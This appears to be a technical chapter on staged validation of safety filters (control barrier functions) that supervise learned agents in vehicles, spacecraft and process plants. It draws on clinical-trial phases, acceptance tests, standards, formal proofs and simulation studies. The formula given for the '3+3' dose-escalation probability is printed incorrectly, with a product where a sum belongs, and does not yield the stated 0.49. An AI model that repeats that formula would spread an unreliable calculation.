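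A glass door shows how a scenario moves between the groups. The braking filter's optical distance sensor may measure the distance to the wall behind the door. This scenario is unknown and hazardous until somebody thinks of it or a collision reveals it, after which it is known and hazardous. The team can then add an ultrasonic sensor or exclude buildings with glass doors from the operating domain. If a test confirms that the remedy works, the scenario is no longer hazardous. The remedy may create new hazards, so the team repeats the process. Hess and colleagues describe this as a repeated cycle between specification and evaluation, and warn that it takes a long time and can't guarantee that the team finds every dangerous condition.

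The two hazardous groups need different evidence. The team can show that each test of a known scenario passes, but it can only search for unknown scenarios, for instance through long drives or random simulations, and estimate how much it has missed. A simple estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the number of conditions that turned up exactly once. If 1,000 hours of driving produced five dangerous conditions that each appeared in only one hour, the next 1,000 hours will probably produce about five new ones. This holds only while the vehicle drives in the same surroundings.

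### Exposure in clinical trials

Clinical trials also limit how many people a mistake can affect. Before a drug's first trial in humans, a regulator and an ethics committee review the laboratory and animal results. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people and tests mainly for safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 involves between 300 and 3,000. In phase 4, after approval, researchers continue to look for rare harms.

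Exposure also grows step by step within phase 1. In the traditional "3+3" design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of those three has a severe side effect. Escalation stops if two or more patients have severe side effects at the same dose.

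If p is the probability that a dose severely harms a patient, the probability that the trial moves up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³

At p = 0.3 this comes to 0.49, so a dose that severely harms 30% of patients passes about half the time. A pass with so few patients is weak evidence of safety and justifies only the next small step. The small number of patients also limits the damage if the drug is harmful.

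The spacing of a rollout also matters. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before dosing others. A team that switches on a new filter across a whole fleet of agents overnight takes a comparable risk.

The table compares the four practices, with the two acceptance tests in separate rows.

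| Practice | Entry condition | Evidence | Who decides | What a failure sends back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context | Written assumptions about the future vehicle | Tests against the assumed requirements, then a check of each assumption | The integrator, after a safety assessment | The mismatch, to the supplier or the vehicle's designers |
| Factory acceptance test | Finished logic solver and software, with a test plan | Outputs for simulated inputs | Usually the plant's owner, whose engineers attend | The logic, to the supplier |
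| Site acceptance test | Installed system, no hazardous material yet | Response of the chain from sensor to valve | An assessment team with a senior member from outside the design team | The device, the wiring or the requirement; start-up waits |
| ISO 21448 cycle | Identified hazards and acceptance criteria | Passed tests of known scenarios, statistics on unknown ones | Whoever approves the release | The new scenario, to the specification or the design |
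| Clinical phase | Acceptable safety results from the phase before | Side effects and benefits in a limited group | The trial's sponsor, often advised by an independent committee; the regulator can stop the trial | The dose, the choice of patients or the drug itself |

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A drug stays the same molecule from phase 1 to phase 3, but an agent may change every week. This weakens the assumptions behind a safety element out of context. An integrator can look up a sensor's error in a data sheet and expect it to stay roughly the same. But to check the assumption that the agent fails to brake at most once in 1,000 hours, the integrator has to measure the failure rate, and measure it again after each update.

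A large sample is also less informative than in medicine. Patients' bodies differ, but three thousand vehicles running the same agent share all its flaws. Adding vehicles only tests that one agent on more streets and in more kinds of weather.

In a process plant, the events that require a shutdown are mostly independent of the shutdown system, but with a learned agent, the events that require the filter to intervene can depend on the filter itself. If developers train the agent with the filter switched on, the agent can come to rely on it, for example by approaching obstacles at full speed because the filter always brakes. The agent's route also determines which scenarios the vehicle meets, so updating the agent can introduce unknown scenarios after the team thought it had found most of them.

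Some assumptions cannot be tested before deployment. The National Academies discuss detectors meant to recognise unfamiliar objects. Engineers can measure such a detector's error rate only on unfamiliar objects they already have, and they cannot check whether these resemble the ones the system will encounter later. Staged exposure is a reasonable response, though it doesn't solve the problem.

### Standards for supervising learned components

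No current standard or guidance document for learned components contains a plan for validating a safety filter in stages, but several cover parts of one.

The most general source is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and a safety filter is such a function. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise its two classifications. The usage level, from A1 to D, shows how closely the AI is tied to the safety function. The technology class, from I to III, shows how far existing functional safety standards can be applied to the AI. The technical report also suggests three architectures: a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the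 AI to safe actions, and redundant models whose outputs are combined. A filter with a backup controller uses the first two.

Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to the refuelling of ships with hydrogen. A learned model forecasts how a leak will spread and shows the forecast to operators, while a separate conventional system shuts the operation down when the gas concentration reaches a limit. Flehmig and colleagues place the model at level D, which is for AI that is separated enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. An agent that drives a vehicle is harder to place at this level, because it might delay the filter if the two share a processor, and even on separate hardware it determines how often the filter has to act.

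TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Hess and colleagues note that it stresses the value of supervision without analysing how particular kinds of safety filter contribute to functional safety. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part of the successor again includes conventional functions that guard AI systems. The comment period on the draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

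ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI but leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards. Its chapters on testing proceed from the AI component through integration to safety validation, and a later chapter covers re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Hess and colleagues report that the specification requires logic that supervises the AI and keeps it within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI.

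Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, place the learned model under ISO/PAS 8800 and keep a conventional monitor around it under ISO 26262. Engineers can test the monitor with established methods such as fault injection. Unless the monitor can intervene in all failure modes of the component it guards, the learned component keeps some of the safety requirements, a condition that matters for every filter. In their example, a learned model estimates a battery's charge, and a simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery overheats. The monitor handles only some of the possible faults, so the learned model still needs its own safety evidence.

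*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. The objection applies to filters too. The criterion that the braking filter may fail in at most 1 critical event in 100 came from such a breakdown, in which all the numbers were invented. In a real project, the corresponding numbers may be the weakest part of the argument.

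In the SACE guidance (current version 1.1, July 2026), Hawkins and colleagues ask that a runtime monitor be independent of the components it watches, though it may use the same inputs. They consider choosing the correct bounds one of the biggest challenges. They also suggest monitoring trends, because slowly worsening behaviour can be an early warning. For a filter, the number of interventions per week would be an obvious trend to follow.

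SACE also compares kinds of evidence. Tests on the real system are the most relevant but never cover everything. Simulation can cover rare and dangerous situations early, provided that the simulated world is realistic enough. A formal proof covers every case within a model, but someone has to show that the model matches the system, so SACE calls for combining proofs with tests. SACE covers only the time before deployment, so a plan for the stages in which the agent gradually gets more freedom has to draw on other fields, above all clinical trials.

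### A stage plan for a filter

The plan below combines these practices for the braking filter. Authority here means how much of the operating domain the agent may use while relying on the filter for protection. The numbers are illustrative and build on the criteria in the previous section.

| Stage | What runs | What a pass supports | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | The formula with its numbers | The design is safe if its assumptions hold | A permitted action satisfies the constraint everywhere in the safe set; all errors together use less than the 1 m margin |
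| 2. Isolated simulation | The filter's code, scripted actions and a simulated vehicle | The code does what the design promises | No violation in 299 randomly drawn critical events or with constant full acceleration; at most 1 action in 1,000 changed in normal driving |
| 3. Hardware | The final computer with a simulated vehicle, then a real vehicle and a foam obstacle | The filter is fast enough, and sensors and brakes match the assumptions | Response within 50 ms in every cycle; full braking within 100 ms of each injected sensor fault; measured braking of at least 5 m/s² |
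| 4. Observe-only operation | Filter and agent on live data, with a safety driver in charge | The agent and the site match the assumptions | No failure of the agent to brake in 3,000 hours; few unneeded interventions in the filter's log |
| 5. Limited authority | An active filter on a few vehicles, at up to 3 m/s, with an attendant | Filter and agent work together where a mistake does little harm | 10,000 hours without a violation or an unneeded hard stop, then a higher speed |
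| 6. Full authority | An active filter in the whole operating domain | The risk stays acceptable while the records confirm it | No final gate; a return to stage 5 after any violation, or if the agent fails to brake more than once in 1,000 hours |

The 299 events and the 3,000 hours come from the same calculation. If the filter failed in 1 critical event in 100, the probability of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A clean result therefore supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, assuming that the simulated events resemble real ones. Likewise, an agent that fails to brake once in 1,000 hours has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without a failure. Even an agent ten times better than required would fail the 3,000-hour gate about one time in four.

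At the rates assumed earlier, the agent fails to brake about ten times in the 10,000 hours of stage 5, and only about one of those failures becomes a critical event. One event is almost no evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 100, so that evidence has to come from stages 2 and 3. Stage 5 is more useful for measuring unneeded braking and finding conditions nobody thought of. Results at 3 m/s don't apply at 6 m/s, where the vehicle needs four times the distance to stop, so the speed has to increase in steps.

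Someone from outside the development team should make the decision at each gate. Hawkins and colleagues call for more independent design reviewers as the risk increases, so a high-risk system may need a reviewer from another organisation. The same scale seems sensible for gates. After a failure, the work returns to the earliest stage that should have prevented it, which is often earlier than the stage where the failure appeared. For example, if the vehicle touches the foam obstacle because the brakes respond slowly, the team has to go back to stage 1, where the margin calculation left out the brakes' delay.

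### Which stages to repeat after a change

For each stage, the team lists everything the result depended on, such as the formula, the code, the computer, the sensors, the site and the agent's version. When a listed item changes, the team repeats the earliest stage that lists it and all later stages. It may skip a later stage only if it explains in writing why the change can't affect that stage's result and the person who decides at the gate agrees.

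| Change | First stage to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads join the operating domain | 1. Proof | Weaker braking changes the safe set |
| The new speed sensor has twice the error | 1. Proof | The error is part of the margin |
| A bug fix or a new compiler | 2. Isolated simulation | The formula is the same, but the program is not |
| A new computer with the same code | 3. Hardware | The response time may change |
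| A new version of the agent | 4. Observe-only operation | The agent may fail to brake more often or trigger more interventions |
| A new site within the operating domain | 4. Observe-only operation | The site may not match its description |

Some repetitions are quick. If the speed error doubles, the total from the margin calculation rises from 0.8 m to about 0.92 m. That is still within 1 m, so the proof needs only a new line of arithmetic before the simulations are rerun with the larger error.

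If the team kept its logs, it can check a changed threshold without new runs. The vehicle that braked 1.23 s early failed a limit of 1 s, but the same recording passes with a limit of 1.3 s. It is tempting to move a limit after seeing the result, so this kind of change needs the independent decision most.

Updates to the agent take the most validation time of any entry in the table because they are so frequent. A fleet of 30 vehicles running around the clock needs a little over four days to collect the 3,000 hours for stage 4. A team that updates its agent every week would therefore spend more than half of its time on that stage, before any hours of limited authority. To reduce that share, the team can update less often, run more vehicles, or design the filter for an agent that fails to brake far more often than the current one does. The 3,000 hours follow from the limit of one failure in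 1,000 hours, so a filter designed for ten times as many failures needs only 300.

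## Checking the filter by proof and calculation

The first stage of that plan needs neither a vehicle nor a simulator. A proof covers every combination of starting distance and speed, while a test run covers only one. Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a tutorial on common misuses of CBFs, that without a proof of forward invariance, a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next. By the calculation that gave the 299 simulated events, a million runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 in a million, and only for situations like those in the runs.

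### What has to be proved

Kim finds that many safety claims rest on a circular argument. The designers assume that h is a CBF and conclude that the plant stays safe. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but they skip the hard part, which is showing that h is a CBF. Kim therefore calls h a candidate CBF until someone verifies the CBF condition under the plant's real actuator limits, and only then a valid CBF.

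A proof for a filter has to establish three things:

- The safe set contains no harmful state.
- In every state of the safe set, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the CBF condition.
- The filter's optimisation problem always has a solution when all constraints and actuator limits apply together, and this solution does not jump between neighbouring states.

If the filter's output jumps, the equations of motion may have no well-defined solution, and the invariance theorem no longer applies. Kim notes that real solvers can cause such jumps by switching from one active constraint to another or through numerical tolerances.

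### The proof for the braking filter

Hess and colleagues place the obstacle at x = 0, so the vehicle approaches from negative x and its distance to the obstacle is −x. The harmful states are those with x > 0. In this notation the filter uses

h = −x − v²/(2·5) and α(h) = 2h

If h is zero or more, then −x is at least v²/10. Since v²/10 is never negative, −x is not negative, so the vehicle has not passed the obstacle. The safe set therefore contains no harmful state.

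The position changes at the rate v and the speed at the rate a, which gives

dh/dt = −v − v·a/5 = −v(1 + a/5)

Under full braking, a is −5, so the bracket is zero and h stays constant. The CBF condition requires dh/dt ≥ −2h, which a dh/dt of zero satisfies wherever h is zero or more. Full braking is thus a permitted action that meets the condition everywhere in the safe set. This holds for any v, including when the vehicle is standing still or reversing.

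For a vehicle moving forward, the condition comes down to the acceleration limit given earlier, here with b = 5:

a ≤ 5(2h/v − 1)

While h is zero or more, this limit is at least −5, so at least one action lies between full braking and the limit, and the optimisation problem has a solution. Coasting is allowed until 2h = v. At 6 m/s, braking therefore starts at 6.6 m, as found earlier, compared with 3.6 m for a switching filter.

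The factor 2 in α affects only when the filter starts braking. With α(h) = kh, the filter allows coasting until h falls to v/k, so at 6 m/s it would start braking 4.2 m from the obstacle for k = 10 and 9.6 m from it for k = 1. The proof holds for both values because full braking keeps h constant whatever k is. But k = 1 would not suit the operating domain, where the obstacle is guaranteed to be visible only from 8 m.

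The filter would pass even full acceleration if the vehicle stood still exactly at x = 0, because dh/dt is then zero for every action. In exact mathematics, a vehicle that starts with h > 0 never reaches this state, because the condition implies that h is still at least h(0)·e^(−2t) after t seconds. A real filter acts in steps. If the vehicle starts in this state, the filter detects the error one 10 ms step later, after the vehicle has moved a harmless 0.15 mm at 3 m/s². Kim still recommends stating whether a safety claim holds in continuous time or for a filter that acts in steps. The 1 m margin in the criteria must cover such differences as well as the sensor errors and the delay.

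### Candidates that fail

The obvious first candidate for this vehicle is the distance itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which contains no action. At 6 m/s and 2 m from the obstacle, h falls at 6 m/s while α allows 4 m/s, and no brake can change that at once. The usual remedy is a high-order CBF, which applies the condition twice. The designer first limits the speed to k₁ times the distance, then limits how fast the remaining margin k₁d − v may fall:

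a ≤ −k₁v + k₂(k₁d − v)

When the margin is used up, the last term is zero and the filter has to brake at k₁v. With a top speed of 6 m/s and brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the candidate is valid as long as k₁ is at most 5/6. With k₁ = 2, the filter would have to brake at 12 m/s² at top speed. At k₁ = 5/6, the filter requires a distance of 7.2 m at top speed, twice the real stopping distance. The proof also depends on the speed limit, since no positive k₁ works for arbitrarily high speeds. Kim lists this kind of restriction on the operating domain as a legitimate way to make a candidate valid.

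Weak brakes can invalidate a good candidate. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and h still assumes 5, full braking gives dh/dt = −v/5. The condition then fails wherever h is below v/10, a strip along the border of the safe set that is 0.6 m wide at 6 m/s. To rule this out, Hess and colleagues describe a robust version of the condition:

sup over u in U of inf over w in W of ∇h(x)·f(x, u, w) ≥ −α(h(x))

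Here w stands for any disturbance in a known set W. The infimum selects the worst case, so a single action has to work against every disturbance in W. If the brakes can deliver anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the team has to use 4 m/s² in h, and the stopping distance at an initial speed of 6 m/s grows to 4.5 m.

A candidate can also look valid because the model is too easy to control. Many robot studies assume that the robot follows speed commands instantly. Such a robot can always stop where it is, so almost any rule that keeps its next position clear of obstacles will prevent collisions with stationary ones. Kim tested a rule of this kind in 100 simulated runs per setting. The robot never collided without inertia, but with inertia it collided in 87% to 93% of runs. A reviewer should therefore check that the proof and the experiments use the same kind of dynamics as the real machine.

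### Proof by computer

Few plants allow a proof this short. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper on filters that rely on a backup controller, describes verifying a CBF as "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear plants with tight actuator limits. Several kinds of program can do part of the verification.

Sum-of-squares programming looks for an algebraic reason why a quantity cannot be negative. The braking filter has a simple one:

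−x = h + v²/10

The right-hand side is h plus a square, so −x cannot be negative where h is nonnegative. A sum-of-squares program searches for such decompositions automatically. Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, showed that for plants with polynomial equations, the safety of a CBF is equivalent to a pair of sum-of-squares constraints. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) includes actuator limits, such as each motor's maximum torque, and still needs only one convex optimisation problem to check a given h, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

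The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. To check a polynomial of degree 8, a standard program works with a matrix of 15 rows for two state variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) therefore describes the method as tractable in theory but intractable in practice once problems grow. The earlier methods it covers for finding h as well as checking it alternate between groups of unknowns and are not guaranteed to reach the best answer. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses the technique to enlarge the set that a backup controller can protect, and leaves plants with more state variables to future work on a variant that needs less computation.

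Satisfiability solvers search for a counterexample, a state in which h is zero or more and every permitted action violates the condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, h is valid. These solvers can handle sines, exponentials and neural networks, which sum-of-squares programs generally cannot, but they are slow.

Speed matters most when h is a neural network, which designers train when they cannot find a formula. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small regions. In each region they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the plant's equations. If the pessimistic bounds satisfy the CBF condition, the region passes. If even the optimistic bounds violate it, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the program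 splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

The braking vehicle shows why splitting is necessary. Under full braking, dh/dt is the sum of −v and +v, which is always zero. For speeds between 5 and 6 m/s, a crude program that bounds each term separately can place the sum only between −1 and 1, so it can confirm the condition only where h is at least 0.5 m. For speeds between 5.9 and 6 m/s, the bounds shrink to ±0.1, and the program can confirm the condition from 0.05 m. Linear bounds would give exactly zero in this example, but they are loose wherever a function curves. Vertovec and colleagues needed the finest regions where h or the CBF condition was close to zero. A designer can make the check easier by leaving some slack. For example, if h assumes braking at 4.5 m/s² and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², h rises under full braking.

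Vertovec and colleagues certified all six of their test problems on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two networks, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the satisfiability solver dReal. It took 25 and 145 seconds on two other problems, on which dReal ran out of time. The hardest problem required 36 minutes and about three million regions, even though its network was no larger than those that took seconds, so network size is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

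Reachability computation calculates the largest safe set on a grid of states, so it does not need a candidate. Wabersich and colleagues use a grid of 101 by 201 points for an inverted pendulum with two state variables. At 100 points per variable, a system with six variables would need a trillion points. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* puts the practical limit below six state variables.

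The same pendulum shows that a simpler proof can leave the system less freedom to move. Wabersich and colleagues designed a backup controller from a simplified linear model, chose an ellipse of states within which this controller could keep the pendulum, and confirmed by numerical optimisation that the ellipse is forward invariant under the true equations. Calculated from their figures, the ellipse covers only about 17% of the permitted angles and speeds. No filter could keep the pendulum safe in part of the remaining region, because the motor can hold it only up to about 0.15 radians from upright and the constraints permit 0.3.

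For linear plants with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters* proves that any convex set in which the plant can be kept yields a valid CBF directly, provided the origin is in the set's interior. The CBF's value h is one minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for the state to lie on its edge, so a state halfway from the origin to the edge has h = 0.5. The team still has to compute the set, but established tools do this for larger plants than sum-of-squares or reachability programs can handle.

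The methods differ most in what they leave the team with when a proof fails:

| Method | Output when the proof fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic proof | A state that breaks the condition, or no result | With such a state, h is invalid; without one, the question stays open |
| Sum-of-squares programming | No decomposition of the chosen degree | h may still be valid; a higher degree may work |
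| Satisfiability solver | A counterexample or a timeout | A counterexample needs checking by substitution, because some solvers work with a tolerance; a timeout settles nothing |
| Reachability computation | A safe set that leaves out part of the candidate's set | The missing states are unsafe, unless grid error explains the difference |
| Linear bounds on a neural h | A counterexample or undecided regions | With a counterexample, h is invalid; undecided regions need more splitting |

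Certifying a filter on 99% of the safe set does not prove that it is 99% safe, because the plant may move from the certified region into the remaining 1%. A counterexample is more useful because it points to a specific repair. The team can change h, α or the operating domain, but it cannot change the plant's dynamics or actuator limits by rewriting the proof.

### When constraints conflict

A filter that guards against several hazards needs an action that satisfies all its constraints at once, and proving each constraint separately does not show that such an action exists. For example, if the vehicle carries standing passengers, the team might forbid braking harder than 3 m/s². The CBF condition allows an acceleration of at most 5(2h/v − 1), and the new limit requires at least −3. The vehicle can meet both only while h is at least 0.2v, which is 1.2 m at 6 m/s. Closer to the border, the solver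 finds no solution, although either constraint could still be satisfied alone.

A larger factor in α shrinks this region but cannot remove it. At h = 0 the term with the factor vanishes, so the condition requires braking at 5 m/s² whatever α is. The team has to redefine h using a braking rate of 3 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at a speed of 6 m/s to 6 m.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reduce this kind of check to a routine calculation for linear plants with linear safety limits. They group the constraints that act on the same combination of actuator commands. Each constraint in a group sets either a lower or an upper bound on that combination. If the groups are independent and the actuator limits can be checked separately for each, the filter has a solution exactly when, in every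 group, the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound, with the actuator limits included. These comparisons are linear in the state, so a linear program can check them over a whole region. The program can also return a table of non-negative multipliers as a certificate, which a reviewer can verify by matrix multiplication without trusting the solver.

One example is a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, an acceleration u between −2 and 2, and five safety limits, one of which is x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the left-hand side is 0.2 and changes at the rate u − 2.8. With α(h) = h, it may fall at a rate of at most 0.2, so u must be at least 2.6. This is more than the actuator can deliver, even though the state satisfies all five limits and belongs to the set in which the original filter was supposed to work.

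Mousavi and colleagues repaired the design in two steps. They first halved the factor that limits the speed toward each of the two position limits. At position 2, which is 3 units from the limit at −1, the permitted speed toward that limit drops from 3 to 1.5, which excludes the state that caused the problem. They then computed the smallest common factor for the final condition at which the filter has a solution everywhere in the reduced set. This factor is 7/19, or about 0.37, and they chose 0.4. The critical state is the corner at position 2.5 and velocity −1.75. With a factor of 0.2, one constraint there requires u to be at least 1.4 and another requires it to be at most 0.33. With 0.4, u can be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.25.

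This result helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Kim warns that a steep α makes the CBF condition harder to satisfy, while Mousavi and colleagues prove that raising the final factor can only relax it within the set. In a high-order CBF, both can be right. Raising the earlier factor, k₁ in the braking example, lets the plant approach the border faster and admits states from which the plant cannot recover. Raising the final factor leaves the set unchanged and permits more actions in each state. A team that adjusts both together may therefore misjudge which change helped.

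Mousavi and colleagues can also identify cases where adjusting the final factor will not help. They check each corner of the set, and if the constraints conflict at a corner where this factor is multiplied by zero, changing it cannot remove the conflict. The passenger example fails for the same reason. Their theorem does not cover that example directly, because h contains the square of the speed, but with only one actuator command, the bounds are easy to compare by hand.

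An aircraft simulation shows the risk of leaving out a constraint that shares an actuator with another. The limits on sideslip and sideways load both act on the rudder. A filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. The filter with all the limits kept it to 0.00771 g, using only two clipping operations and some fixed arithmetic at run time, with no optimisation. Mousavi and colleagues treat this run as empirical support because their certificates apply to the linear design model, not to the nonlinear aircraft.

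### Filters learned without a model

All these proofs need the plant's equations, or at least bounds on them, because the CBF condition contains the rate f(x, u) at which the state changes. Some filters don't need a model. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Princeton for people driving in a racing simulator, without using the simulator's internal equations. A neural network learned from simulated driving how safe each action is in each state, and the filter picks the action closest to the driver's among those the network rates as safe enough.

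Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value function is a valid CBF. Their filter, however, runs on a learned approximation, and the proof does not bound its error. The approximation could be wrong in a state that the training runs never reached, and without a model no program can search for such an error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters* also uses a learned approximation to speed up its filter, and its formal guarantees likewise apply only to the exact version.

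The evidence for such a filter therefore has to be statistical. In a study with 83 participants, Oh and colleagues found that driving was significantly safer with the filter than without it. Compared with a conventional filter, it left drivers more control and was at least as robust. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but it does not put an upper limit on how often the filter fails. To support a limit of 1 failure in 100 critical events, a team would need about as many failure-free events as the 299 in the stage plan. A limit of 1 in a million would require about three million.

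The main advantage of testing a filter separately is also weaker when the evidence is statistical. Unlike a proof, a failure rate measured with human drivers applies only to the states those drivers reach, and a new agent may spend much of its time in other states. After an agent update, a team with a learned filter should probably return to isolated simulation, while a team with a proved filter could restart at observe-only operation.

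Designers can prove a filter safe without a model of the plant if they assume enough about the plant's structure. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) constructs the set of permitted actions without requiring knowledge of the functions in the plant's equations, and proves that the plant stays within a set distance of a reference path at all times. The proof holds for every plant in a defined class, so a team using this method has to show that its own plant belongs to that class. This is a smaller task than identifying a full model but still requires engineering evidence.

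### Whether the proof is worth its cost

Hess and colleagues warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller. This warning applies above all to plants with many state variables or an uncertain model. When certification does take that much effort, the team has replaced one laborious task with another.

As a possible reply, Hess and colleagues also suggest that one proof can cover a class of similar scenarios that a test programme would have to sample one by one. They call this an open requirement, still to be substantiated, and want the savings measured against the processes that current standards prescribe.

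The braking filter partly supports the reply. If b replaces 5, full braking still keeps h constant, so the same algebra covers dry and wet roads, as long as b is no higher than the braking the road allows. It also covers every speed and distance in the safe set. A tester who tried ten values each of braking, speed and distance would need 1,000 runs and would still miss the values in between.

But the class excludes scenarios that change in ways the formula does not describe. If the obstacle moves toward the vehicle at 1 m/s, full braking gives dh/dt = −1, and the condition fails wherever h is below 0.5 m. Kim calls such motion a virtual drift. The filter cannot control it, so it has to rely on an assumed maximum speed for the obstacle. If a pedestrian steps out 2 m ahead of a vehicle moving at 6 m/s, the vehicle is immediately outside the safe set, and the proof does not cover that case.

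How often the agent changes may matter more than the size of the class. If the proof takes as much work as validating the agent, it saves little effort for the first version. It saves more with each later version because it still holds after the agent is updated, though the team has to repeat observe-only operation every time. For a controller that never changes, the objection that the proof isn't worth the work is much harder to answer.

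## Testing the filter in simulation without the agent

A proof applies to the filter's formula, but the vehicle runs a program written from that formula. The program may contain a wrong sign, rely on a solver that sometimes fails to find a solution, or receive its readings late. Simulation tests the program itself, and simulated collisions do no damage. It also lets the team replace the agent with something that behaves worse than any agent it would deploy.

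### The test rig and the stand-in

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) describes a small software framework for testing safety filters in simulation. A tester defines the plant's equations, the states to avoid, a start state, a duration and two controllers, one untrusted and one safe. At each step, the framework passes the observed state to both controllers, gives their commands to the filter's logic, applies the command it returns, and updates the plant's state. It records how close the plant came to the states to avoid, how long each decision took, how often the filter switched between controllers, and what share of the time each controller was in control.

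The rig should store the plant's true state separately from the readings it sends to the filter, so that a tester can inject a sensor error without corrupting the record of what happened.

The untrusted controller that stands in for the agent can be very crude because, as *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) notes, the filter doesn't depend on what kind of controller it supervises. In a car-following example, Miller and colleagues use a rule that accelerates as hard as possible when the car is too far behind the leader and brakes as hard as possible otherwise.

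The simplest stand-in for the agent issues a constant command, such as coasting or full acceleration. The choice of command can substantially change the result. Suppose a switching filter's braking takes effect 0.1 s late, and the vehicle reaches the border of the safe set at 5.7 m/s. It overshoots by 0.57 m if it coasts, but by 0.94 m if it accelerates at 3 m/s², which brings it to 6 m/s before the brakes act.

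Random commands that change quickly rarely push the vehicle hard toward the border. If the rig draws a new acceleration between −5 and +3 m/s² every 10 ms, the commands average −1 m/s² and the vehicle brakes gently. This tests whether the filter can handle a jumpy input, but holding each random command for about a second pushes the vehicle harder.

Commands recorded from a human driver or an earlier agent are realistic until the filter first intervenes. After that, the vehicle is slower than it was in the recording, and the remaining commands no longer fit the situation. Recordings are therefore better for finding unneeded interventions than for testing what happens after a necessary one.

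A stand-in that reacts to the plant avoids this problem. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) simulates a race between two model cars, uses one fixed planning algorithm to drive both, and adds the filter under test to one of them. It tests every filter on the same 1,000 random seeds, so the starting conditions match and a difference in the results is less likely to come from luck.

### Choosing the start states

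Most states in a safe set are easy for the filter because they are far from the border. If a tester draws the braking vehicle's distance evenly between 0 and 8 m and its speed between 0 and 6 m/s, and discards the unsafe combinations, only about 1.5% of the remaining states lie within 10 cm of the border. A better method is to draw a speed, compute the stopping distance, and add a chosen margin of, say, 0, 1 or 10 cm. If h is too complicated to solve for a border state, the tester can take one safe and one unsafe state and repeatedly halve the line between them until h is close to zero.

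The most detailed published example of a test without an agent is for a spacecraft. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a CBF filter that controls which way a small satellite points. The filter has to keep a sensor pointed away from the Sun, the battery charged, one side of the satellite cool, and the rotation speeds of the satellite and its three reaction wheels (spinning masses that turn the satellite) within limits. A stand-in for the agent sent a command of zero throughout.

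The test consisted of 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each. The start states were chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. This covers the range of each variable evenly, though not every combination of values. The start states were kept 5% away from the limits, and any that already violated a constraint were discarded.

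The filter maintained all the counted constraints in 98.32% of the runs and failed in the other 84. In 49 of those failures, the satellite broke more than one constraint. Failures were more common when two of the wheels started near their speed limits, which makes sense because a wheel at its limit can no longer turn the satellite in one direction.

These failures are informative because they occurred without noise, disturbances or any action from the stand-in. The satellite started inside every limit and still left the safe set, so the combined constraints probably did not define a set that the wheels could always keep it in. McQuinn and colleagues also let the desired command pass through unchanged whenever the solver failed. This is convenient in a study, but in the braking filter it would release the brakes when they were most needed.

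A second experiment used a deliberately aggressive controller that swung the satellite toward new orientations. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its rotation limits within seconds of each command, and its stored energy fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, the satellite violated only the communication constraint, by a small amount that the designers had allowed. The experiment was a single run from one starting state, so it illustrates how the filter works but provides little evidence of how often it fails.

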